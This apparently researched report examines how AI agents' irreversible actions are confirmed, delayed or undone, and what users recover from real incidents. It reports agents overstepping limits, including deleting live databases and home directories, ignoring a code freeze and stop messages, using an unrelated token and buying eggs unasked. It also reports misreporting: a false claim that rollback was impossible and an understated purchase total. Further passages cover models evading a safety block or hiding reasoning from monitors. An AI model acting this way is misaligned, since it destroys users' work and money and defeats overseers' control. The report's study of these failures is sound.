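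OpenAI has repeated the test of how often its models ask first. OpenAI (2025) gives figures for a version of Operator based on the o3 model. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) covers Operator's successor, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) compares seven later models, two of which are included here.

| Model | Published | All actions that need confirmation | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages |
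|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | 92% | – | – |
| Operator with o3 | May 2025 | 94% | 100% | – |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 91.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 94% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 98% | 99% |

The overall confirmation rate has hardly changed in a year and a half. Small differences mean little, partly because the ChatGPT agent card lists the two Operator models at 90.8% and 92.1%, slightly below the figures published earlier. OpenAI also thinks the 91.0% is too low because the test wrongly counted many confirmations as missing. In tests, models ask before almost every payment, but in real use a journalist who asked Operator to find cheap eggs received a delivery he had not approved.

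An agent that asks first can still do harm if the user approves the wrong thing or the agent doesn't realise that an action needs approval. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) provides more useful evidence because it measures outcomes. OpenAI tested models in realistic office applications, with and without a written policy on when to ask. The failure rates in the table are probably much higher than in everyday use, because the tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions.

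| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

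The policy prevented more than half of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures but only about an eighth of GPT-6 Astra's. The break-even formula predicts part of this difference, since asking can prevent fewer failures when *p* is lower, but it doesn't explain why the proportional reduction was smaller too. Perhaps GPT-6 Astra already avoided the errors that are easiest to recognise and didn't identify the remaining ones as actions that needed approval. A payment is easy to recognise, but a leak may consist of attaching the wrong file to an ordinary message, and an agent that has mistaken it for the right one has no reason to ask. The policy had no measurable effect on GPT-6 Astra's leaks.

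Besides having Operator ask for confirmation, OpenAI trained the model to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions, which amounts to choosing to do nothing. On sites such as email services, Operator also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. Pausing raises *d*, because a user who is watching can object while the agent is still working.

### Why people stop reading the question

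Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates don't prove that people are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% of them were fine.

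Anthropic measured carelessness more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. 143 testers refused it, which puts *q* at 13.6%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

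People would probably take more care with their own files than these testers did with files they had no stake in, but the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic also published the result to support a product that replaces most of these prompts. The fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect tiredness or differences between fast and slow testers. Even if owners were three times as careful as the testers, they would miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

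At such rates, asking may no longer be worthwhile. In the permanent deletion example, the break-even value of *q* is 10%. A question costs $0.25 and saves an average of $0.43 early in the session, but only $0.13 after 50 prompts.

But the agent shouldn't then delete the file without asking. The break-even formula compares only asking and acting, and both can be worse than doing nothing. If clearing out an unwanted file is worth $2, the expected values are:

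| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Delete without asking | −$0.60 |
| Ask a user who catches 80% of errors | $1.15 |
| Ask a user who catches 13.6% of errors | −$0.51 |
| Leave the file alone | $0 |

Much of the decline in *q* may be a reasonable response to being asked too many harmless questions. Suppose it costs a user $0.25 to read a prompt properly, and approving a dangerous command costs $50. If one prompt in 20 is dangerous, careful reading saves up to $2.50 per prompt on average. If the agent adds so many harmless questions that only one in 1,000 is dangerous, careful reading saves at most $0.05, and the user is better off skimming. Experience also teaches people to skim, because they can approve hundreds of commands in a row and see nothing go wrong.

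Each unnecessary question therefore takes up the user's time and makes them less likely to catch the next serious error. Adding a prompt "to be safe" may make the system more dangerous. This is a problem for any rule that requires approval before every action that isn't exactly reversible. In the replay by Waghmare and Sufi, such a rule required nearly two thousand approvals.

Some users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. As they gain experience, other users stop approving each action and instead interrupt when something looks wrong.

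Approval fatigue also weakens approval as feedback. If an action has a 5% chance of being wrong and the user catches 80% of errors, an approved action has about a 1% chance of being wrong. If the user catches only 13.6% of errors, that chance is 4.3%. An agent that treats approval as strong evidence in both cases will learn that the mistakes the user missed were what the user wanted.

Users seem to take some questions more seriously than others. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. People may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors. But users see plans less often than permission prompts, and plans concern the purpose of the work, which users know about.

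The wording of a question probably matters too. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks Operator to delete all the emails under a certain label, and Operator selects them and asks whether to go ahead. A user who reads only the question can confirm that deletion was the task, but not that Operator has selected the right emails. A more useful question would include the detail most likely to be wrong. For the salary list, that would be the recipient's company, since both recipients are called Martin.

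### Leaving routine checks to software

Anthropic's Claude Code has an auto mode that replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that examines each tool call before it runs. The classifier is designed to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks an action, Claude can look for a safer method or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026.

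When given the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, the classifier blocked 937, or 89.0%. The testers had caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding their refusals would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%. The testers might have done better if they had seen only a few prompts, all of them serious, but the experiment didn't test that.

The classifier's success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. It can also check facts that a hurried user wouldn't look up. For example, one Git command discards all uncommitted changes, which is harmless if there are none but can destroy a day's work if there are many. The classifier checks the state of the files before it evaluates the command, so it can treat the two cases differently.

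Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his own code but switches back to approving each action when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

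A classifier can block useful work. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions included a block, but that figure doesn't show how many of the blocks were mistaken. The classifier can also miss attacks. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into recorded coding sessions, the classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterwards.

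The experiment used clearly dangerous commands, which a classifier is well suited to detect. A classifier might flag publishing an internal report on a public website as a mistake, and Anthropic describes a case where one did. It is much less likely to predict that a user wants to keep an old budget. Software can therefore handle many questions about danger, leaving the user more attention for questions about what they want.

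### Holding an action back

Waiting is another alternative to asking. An email program can hold a message before sending it, and a coding agent can prepare changes without applying them. Cancelling an action before it takes effect prevents the whole loss, so a delay gives people time to stop an action that they could not undo later.

The best length for the delay depends on how quickly people notice errors. Suppose they take τ hours on average and are equally likely to notice at any moment. A delay of *t* hours then catches a share 1 − e^(−*t*/τ) of the errors. If each hour of delay costs *k*, and nobody can repair anything after the message has gone, the net benefit is

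*p* × *L* × (1 − e^(−*t*/τ)) − *k* × *t*

This is largest when *t* = τ × ln(*p* × *L* / (*k* × τ)), or zero if that number is negative. The delay applies to every message, including the 95% that are correct. With *p* at 0.05, *L* at $50 and τ at one hour, the results are:

| Cost of an hour's delay | Best delay | Errors caught | Net benefit per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 3.9 hours | 98% | $2.25 |
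| $0.25 | 2.3 hours | 90% | $1.67 |
| $1.00 | 55 minutes | 60% | $0.58 |
| $2.50 | None | 0% | $0 |

In this example, the net benefit of asking is $1.75 if the user catches 80% of errors, but only $0.09 if the user catches 13.6%. So if the message isn't urgent, waiting can be much better than asking people who approve everything.

This assumes that the user would eventually notice every error. If the user would notice only one in five, and delay costs $0.25 an hour, the best delay is about 40 minutes and the net benefit falls to $0.08. A delay therefore helps little unless something, such as a daily list of unsent messages, draws attention to the waiting action. Some email programs allow a few seconds to cancel a message, which works for people because they often notice a slip as they press "send". But an agent may send the message while its user is at lunch. If the user takes an hour on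 average to notice an error, a 30-second delay would catch fewer than 1% of errors.

A held message goes out if the user does nothing, so silence counts as consent, whereas a draft waits until the user sends it. Drafts are therefore safer when users often overlook things, but work stops if nobody reads them.

Staged changes let a user review many actions together. According to Anthropic, agents at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, work overnight in auto mode, and engineers review the code in the morning before accepting it. One review at a convenient time replaces dozens of interruptions, and the reviewer can see how the changes fit together. However, a tired reviewer may skim a long list of changes as readily as a series of prompts, and none of Anthropic's figures measure how many errors such reviews catch. Some actions also can't be staged. If an agent contacts an outside service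 overnight, the effects are immediate.

### When nobody knows the answer yet

Asking is useful only if the user knows whether the action is right. When nobody will know until later, waiting gives people a chance to learn more before they act. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when the development would be permanent and the future benefits of preserving the land were uncertain. They showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to hold back, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. In *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, published the same year, Claude Henry similarly concluded that someone who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average will choose irreversible actions too often.

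Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a company's old recordings. Deleting them now would save $3 in storage this month and $12 afterwards. There is a 10% chance that auditors will need the recordings, in which case losing them would cost the company $100. The auditors will say at the end of the month whether they need them.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never delete | $0 |
| Delete now | $15 − $10 = $5.00 |
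| Delete in a month without consulting the auditors | $12 − $10 = $2.00 |
| Wait a month and delete only if the auditors don't need them | 0.9 × $12 = $10.80 |

An agent that looks only at averages would delete the recordings now, because the $15 saving exceeds the expected loss of $10. Waiting costs $3 in storage but more than doubles the expected value, to $10.80. All of this advantage comes from the auditors' answer, without which waiting would be worth $2.00, less than deleting at once. Arrow and Fisher called the difference between these two values of waiting quasi-option value, the value of being able to use information that arrives later.

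A confirmation prompt wouldn't help here because the user doesn't know what the auditors will want. A trash folder that keeps files for 60 days would help as much as waiting, since the company could restore the recordings if the auditors asked for them. Undo has to remain possible until the information arrives, and someone then has to act on it.

Waiting can also remove options. If an agent puts off booking a flight until its user's plans are certain, the flight may sell out. The agent may do better to book now and pay for the right to cancel. If the ticket costs $200 and there is a 10% chance that the user won't travel, the right to a full refund is worth up to $20. If there is only an 80% chance that someone would remember to cancel in time, that right is worth up to $16.

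## Deleted files and databases: what correction achieved

AI agents have deleted users' databases, files and emails, and four widely reported cases show how much the users' objections achieved. In July 2025 the coding agent on the app-building platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs the software-business site SaaStr. In February 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, cleared out the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. In April an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. In July users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had wiped their files.

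| | Replit | OpenClaw | PocketOS | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Change nothing during a code freeze | Suggest what to delete, then wait for approval | Do a routine task in a test environment | Not reported, but users had given the agent full access |
| What the agent deleted | The live database | Hundreds of emails, which it moved to the trash or archive | The live database and its backups | Home directories, which hold a user's files and settings |
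| When the user noticed | Not reported | While it was happening | Within 10 minutes | Not reported |
| What came back | The database, about a day after Lemkin's public complaint | Not reported, though email programs can usually restore such messages | A three-month-old copy at first, and apparently everything three days later | Two developers reported permanent losses |
| What changed afterwards | Replit separated test databases from live ones | The agent saved a rule in its memory | The cloud provider now delays every deletion by 48 hours | OpenAI promised extra safeguards and clearer guidance |

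### Two databases that came back

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes an agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, that was fixing a login problem in a test copy of the service. The agent decided to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, and looked for an access token that would allow it. It found one in an unrelated file and deleted the volume with a single command, which took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy.

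The volume's backups were stored inside the volume, so Crane could restore only a copy from three months earlier. The next day, a Saturday, rental companies had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping these companies rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On April 27, three days after the deletion, he announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms that the customer has all its data back. The loss was therefore compensable, but Saturday's disruption to the rental companies could not be undone. PocketOS had also been running on the old copy for two days by then, so it presumably had to merge the new bookings with the recovered ones.

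Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on its website, but a deletion sent through its API took effect at once. A label such as "deleting a volume is reversible" would therefore have been true for a person using the website but false for the agent, which used the API. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. Had the delay applied to the agent's command, Crane would have objected with more than 47 hours left to undo it.

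In Lemkin's case, a rollback was already available, but the agent said it wasn't. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes his posts from July 19, 2025, in which he wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. According to Fortune (2025), he suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options it had.

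A false report of this kind can make a reversible loss permanent. Replit's *Data recovery*, a guide for users, now lists seven days of history for live databases on one of the company's plans. A user who believed the agent and gave up might find out only after those seven days that the data could have been restored. So it is worth asking the provider what can be recovered after a serious deletion, whatever the agent reports. Even with the database restored, Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*.

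### Too late, ignored, or no copy left

Crane objected quickly by ordinary standards, but the agent needed only one command to do all the damage. The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions were similar. According to OpenAI's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, the agent tried to set up a temporary folder by changing $HOME, the variable that tells programs where to find a user's home directory, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. It was running in a mode without the sandbox that normally limits which files it can change. A user has no time to read and object to such a command, so a sandbox, a delay or a separate copy has to be in place beforehand.

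Yue noticed in time to save some of her emails. By her account on X, she had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction was lost. She sent messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

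A chat message is a weak stop command because the agent has to receive it, interpret it correctly and obey it. Crane mentions a Cursor user who typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" in December 2025. The agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A switch that ends the program or cancels its access to the inbox works even if the agent ignores instructions, but the user has to reach it. If an agent deletes two emails a second and the user needs 90 seconds to get to the computer, the agent will have deleted 180 emails.

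Backups failed at PocketOS for a different reason, because the command that deleted the data also deleted the copies. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deleting a database in a given year, and the backup has a 1% chance of being unusable. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100,000. If the command that deletes the database also deletes the backup, the chance is at least 1 in 1,000, and the backup gives almost no protection against the agent. Moving the backup to another disk helps only if the agent's token does not allow it to delete the backup there.

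Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say which copies the company used for the recovery. An agent with a customer's token presumably can't delete the disaster-recovery copies, but the customer can't restore them either. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover anything. Customers who rely on such copies need to know how long the provider will take to restore them.

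### Why an apology is no evidence of a lesson

When Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken and admitted that it had guessed instead of checking. Tom's Hardware reported that the Replit agent rated its mistake 95 out of 100 for severity and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". These statements sound like remorse, but a language model can produce them from the conversation, which contains the rules, the command and the user's angry messages.

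An agent's apology is weak evidence that it has learned anything, because an agent that will remember nothing after the conversation can apologise just as fluently. Reciting a rule is also weak evidence that the agent will follow it. The PocketOS agent quoted a ban on destructive commands that it said was already in its instructions at the time. Its explanation of why it acted may be wrong too, since the Replit agent was wrong about whether a rollback would work, which is much easier to check.

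Undoing the damage may also erase the agent's apology. The Stack quotes a description of Replit's rollback that says it reverts the conversation with the AI as well as the database. An agent restored this way has no record of what it did. OpenClaw apologised and also wrote a rule into its memory file to show a plan and get approval first. That rule could affect later sessions, but there is no guarantee that the agent will follow it, since the agents that Zhou and colleagues tested often broke rules in their context.

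A better test would put the agent in the same situation again, with a disposable copy of the data. One success would prove little. An agent that deletes the volume in one out of 20 such trials on average has a 36% chance of getting through 20 trials without a deletion, even if it has learned nothing. It would take 59 trials without a deletion to bring that chance below 5%.

People at Replit and Railway learned from the deletions and changed their products. SaaStr reports that within 72 hours Replit announced changes including a planning mode in which the agent cannot alter anything and a default that keeps the agent away from live databases. These measures work even if the agent repeats the mistake. It is less clear whether the PocketOS case changed any agent. In *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, Tom's Hardware reported that it had seen no statement from Cursor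 or Anthropic about their part in the loss by the time the data was recovered.

### Practising on a simulated user

Real losses are poor training material because they are harmful and, judging by the complaints that Tang and colleagues studied, rare. OpenAI created examples without harming anyone. It had noticed that Codex, its coding agent, was more likely to attempt something destructive when it came across changes a user had made while the agent was working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes how the company trained against this. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent received a reward for not reverting them.

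Suppose the agent is renaming a function while the simulated user rewrites part of the same file. The agent may mistake the unfamiliar lines for an error and reset the file to an earlier version. That could destroy an afternoon's work in a real project, but in training the agent misses the reward and the next run starts from a fresh copy.

The agent still learns from mistakes after making them, but this feedback avoids several weaknesses of users' corrections. It doesn't depend on a person noticing the loss, it arrives by the end of the run, and it concerns one specific behaviour. Repairing the damage takes almost no effort because the user's work wasn't real.

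OpenAI measured the result with a test of whether models preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) and *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describe the same training for later models. The blogger thezvi reports a score of 88% for GPT-5.3-Codex in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The July 2026 card for GPT-5.6 adds a second score for both completing the task and leaving the user's work intact.

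| Model | Date of the card | Avoided destructive actions | Also completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | November 2025 | 66% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | November 2025 | 70% | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 75% | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 76% | – |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 88% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 83% | 44% |
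| GPT-5.6 Terra | July 2026 | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | 73% | 32% |

The scores improved, but we can't tell from the table how much of the gain came from the simulated user. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI describes this training, scored only five points above GPT-5.1-Codex, and the two models differed in other ways. The largest increase, to 88%, came when OpenAI also added a prompt telling the agent to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. Training the same model with and without the simulated user would separate these effects.

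With GPT-5.6, OpenAI tried to get the same restraint through training, without extra cautious prompting. OpenAI describes Sol's score as slightly below GPT-5.5's, but Sol fell short in 17% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 12%, so Sol failed about 40% more often. OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, so these failure rates don't estimate how often users lose work.

The second score matters because an agent that did nothing would avoid every destructive action. GPT-5.5 completed the task in half the runs where it left the user's work alone, and Sol did so in about 53%. Sol was a little less careful than GPT-5.5 but slightly more likely to finish the task when it was careful.

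### Actions nobody asked for

OpenAI had evidence before the July deletions that GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, to exceed its instructions. It cut off records of its staff's coding sessions partway and had each model continue them. Another model simulated the tools' responses so that nothing real could be damaged. A monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real sessions inside OpenAI showed an increase of similar size. The absolute rates were low, and no action by Sol received grade 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan.

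OpenAI attributes most of this behaviour to the agent's eagerness to finish the task and its tendency to treat anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. Telling the agent to be especially persistent could make the behaviour worse. This explanation also fits what the PocketOS agent did with the token, though that agent ran on a different company's model.

In one real session at OpenAI, a user allowed Sol to delete three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, shut down the programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It stopped after the user objected, but acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone. The objection may have prevented further deletions, but it could not restore any work already lost. The correction also gave Sol little new information,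 because the user had already provided the correct names.

The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra received about 53% fewer flags of grade 3 or above than Sol on more than 54,000 simulated tasks from OpenAI's staff. OpenAI also tested how the models responded when a second AI system blocked an action as unsafe and told them not to try anything similar. At the highest reasoning effort, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after finishing Astra's training, so the result is some evidence that restraint carries over to new situations. In a separate test with obstacles such as "access denied" messages, Astra looked for a way round in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

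Astra still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval, or gave automated processes wider permissions than they needed. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that models write as they work, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating details in it, which may also explain part of the fall in flags. Sol's planned deletions had been easier to detect because it was unusually open about them.

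### What a good score leaves open

These tests are useful for comparing models, since each model faces the same situations and nobody loses data, but they are less useful for predicting rare accidents. If an agent destroys a home directory once in 100,000 tasks, a simulation of 54,000 tasks has only about a 40% chance of including one such case. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 tasks. At the same rate, a service that runs a million tasks a day would have an average of ten such accidents daily.

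A score of zero for destructive actions therefore doesn't rule out deletions in other settings. In OpenAI's tests with office applications, Sol took no destructive actions when it had the confirmation policy, but it had already deleted real users' files by then. Those deletions happened in a coding tool with the sandbox switched off. The test with conflicting edits would probably have missed them too, because a mistaken path to a home directory doesn't conflict with anything the user has just written.

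The simulations also differ from ordinary use. OpenAI's staff often use the highest reasoning settings, and they know the systems they work on. The simulated tools were good but not perfect. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test, which OpenAI lists as a limitation of its Astra results. Finally, a percentage of destructive actions counts a lost line of code the same as a lost archive.

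### How much weight the four cases can bear

The public cases have the opposite weakness. They describe real losses in detail, but they reached the public because they were dramatic. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. He wrote it before the data was recovered, so many readers may still believe the loss was permanent. Somebody who restores a file from the trash after an agent's mistake has no dramatic story to tell. Published cases therefore probably make undo look less effective than it is. They also leave out every deletion that nobody has noticed yet.

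Most of the details come from people with something at stake. Crane was angry with two suppliers and had contacted lawyers, while Railway and OpenAI were defending their products. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's website did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete the live database, which matters most for the accident. Later summaries can add errors. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) lists entire databases among the losses, but an AI generated that explanation from a news article, so it isn't independent confirmation.

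We also don't know how often these deletions happen, because the reported cases don't come with a total number of sessions. OpenAI spoke of "a handful" of deletions. Five would be one in 2,000 if users had run 10,000 sessions in full-access mode, and one in ten million if they had run 50 million. A single case shows that an agent can delete a live database with a token meant for something else, and a provider can act on that without knowing the rate. But it needs the rate to decide how much delay or inconvenience to accept. Railway's 48-hour window could help estimate the rate, because the company can now count how many deletions customers reverse and how many of those came through the API.

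## Purchases: refunds, disputes and who bears the loss

Shops have long accepted returns, so a user whose agent buys the wrong thing often has a way to get the money back. How much the user recovers depends on how far the order has progressed.

| When the user objects | What the user can do | What may stay lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the seller ships the order | Cancel it | A cancellation fee |
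| After delivery | Return the goods for a refund | Postage, express delivery charges and the user's time |
| After food has spoiled or an event has taken place | Ask the seller to make an exception | Usually the whole price |
| After the seller has refused a refund | Dispute the charge with the card company | More time, and the price if the dispute fails |

Even a full refund returns only the purchase price. Suppose an agent buys an $80 jacket in the wrong size. If return postage costs $9 and the user spends half an hour, worth $10, sending it back, the user gets the $80 but is still $19 worse off. The shop also loses, because it paid for delivery and has to inspect the jacket before reselling it. The seller can't resell a birthday cake or a ticket for last night's concert, so a refund only moves the loss from the buyer to the seller.

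A refund can't make information private again. If an agent orders a pregnancy test through a shared family account, other family members may see the order even if someone cancels it quickly.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In an article reprinted by the NZ Herald, a *Washington Post* journalist describes asking OpenAI's Operator in 2025 to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart. The journalist walked away from his computer, and a few minutes later he learned from a credit card app alert that Operator had bought eggs.

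| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| A dozen eggs | $13.19 |
| Delivery | $7.99 |
| Service fees | $4.00 |
| Priority fee | $3.00 |
| Tip | $3.00 |
| Bag fee | $0.25 |
| Total | $31.43 |

Operator reported the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page hid some of the fees. A user who relied on that report would have underestimated the loss by more than a third.

The journalist had logged in to several grocery services so that Operator could compare prices. Those accounts also stored his card details, so Operator could buy as well as search. The remaining safeguard was OpenAI's rule that Operator must ask before any purchase. The model had to apply that rule itself, and this time it didn't. OpenAI acknowledged the mistake and said it was working on stricter confirmation requirements. The company may therefore have learned from the complaint, but it heard about the problem because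 a journalist asked for comment. The article mentions no refund.

The same journalist caught another of Operator's mistakes before it cost him any money. The agent told him he could get an internet plan for $13 a month, but the plan on the page was $13 less than he was paying. He looked at the page before agreeing to anything.

Published evidence of mistaken purchases is thin, and later articles mostly use invented examples. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, imagines an agent that books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* begins with a hypothetical delivery that the recipient didn't order. OpenAI's early test of Operator recorded one wrong food order in 100 tasks. We can't estimate from this how often agents buy the wrong thing, because mistaken purchases, like deleted files,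 rarely become public when users quietly fix them.

### When the user gave the agent the card

US law protects people well against strangers who use their credit cards. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use, and nothing if a stranger ordered online with only the card's details. Use is unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made the purchase without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit from it.

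The protection is much weaker if the cardholder let the person who overspent use the card. According to the official commentary, a cardholder who lets a relative or co-worker make purchases is liable even when that person goes beyond what the cardholder allowed. The liability ends only when the cardholder tells the card company that that person may no longer use the card.

These rules were written for people, and how they apply to AI agents is unsettled. If a court treats the agent as a tool, the cardholder made the purchase and bears the loss. The commentary gives the same result if the court treats the company behind the agent as someone the cardholder trusted with the card. The journalist's best argument is probably that the agent had no authority to buy anything, since he had only asked it to search. But Instacart received the order from his own account, which might be enough for apparent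 authority, depending mostly on state law. His case would also be weaker if he ate the eggs, because he would then have benefited from the purchase.

A cardholder who fails to object to wrong charges can become liable for later ones. Rogers (2004), writing for a federal appeals court, considered a company whose employee had run up personal charges on its card account. The court held that by repeatedly paying the bills without protest, the company could give the employee apparent authority for later charges. The same argument might apply to a user who ignores a series of small wrong purchases by an agent. Errors the user didn't notice would then be treated as approved, both in law and in the agent's training.

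For debit cards and bank transfers, CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* makes a consumer "fully liable" when someone they trusted exceeds the authority they were given, until the consumer notifies the bank. The underlying definition of an unauthorized transfer, which Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* quotes, may be stricter. It excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the "access device", which includes cards, PINs and other means of starting a payment, and it doesn't mention what the consumer allowed that person to do. A user who gave an agent a bank login only to check a balance may therefore find it harder to dispute a payment than one who gave it a credit card for the same limited purpose. The credit card user can also sometimes withhold a disputed amount, while a debit card payment has already left the user's account.

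If the seller won't settle a dispute, credit card customers can also raise most claims they have against the seller with the card company. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in the customer's state or within 100 miles of their address, so $31.43 of eggs wouldn't usually qualify. The larger obstacle is that the customer needs a valid claim against the seller, and they may not have one if the shop delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

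### A rule for typing errors and a right to change one's mind

Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts. Section 10 covers errors, and Arizona's version is the state legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*. Suppose someone types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's automated order page, which offers no chance to check or correct the order. The customer can get out of the order by telling the shop promptly, returning the goods as the shop reasonably instructs, and not using or benefiting from them.

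This rule applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, such as the shop's order page. It doesn't cover a user whose own agent orders 100 boxes instead of ten, because no individual made the error. It also doesn't apply if the shop's page includes a review step, which a shopping agent can click through in a moment. Where the rule doesn't apply, the user has to rely on the contract and the general law of mistake.

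Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, someone who buys online from a business generally has 14 days to withdraw from the purchase, counted from delivery for goods, and doesn't have to give a reason. It should therefore make no difference whether the user or the agent made the error. The seller refunds the price and standard delivery, but the buyer may have to pay the return postage and doesn't get back any extra charge for faster delivery.

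The right has many exceptions, including food that spoils quickly, goods made to order, and hotel rooms, car hire and leisure events booked for particular dates. It doesn't cover flights either. These exceptions protect sellers from irreversible losses of their own, such as a hotel room that stays empty because someone withdrew the day before. They also exclude many purchases that users would most want to undo. In Wagman's example, the family couldn't use the right to cancel the flights or the hotel.

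### What a signed record can prove

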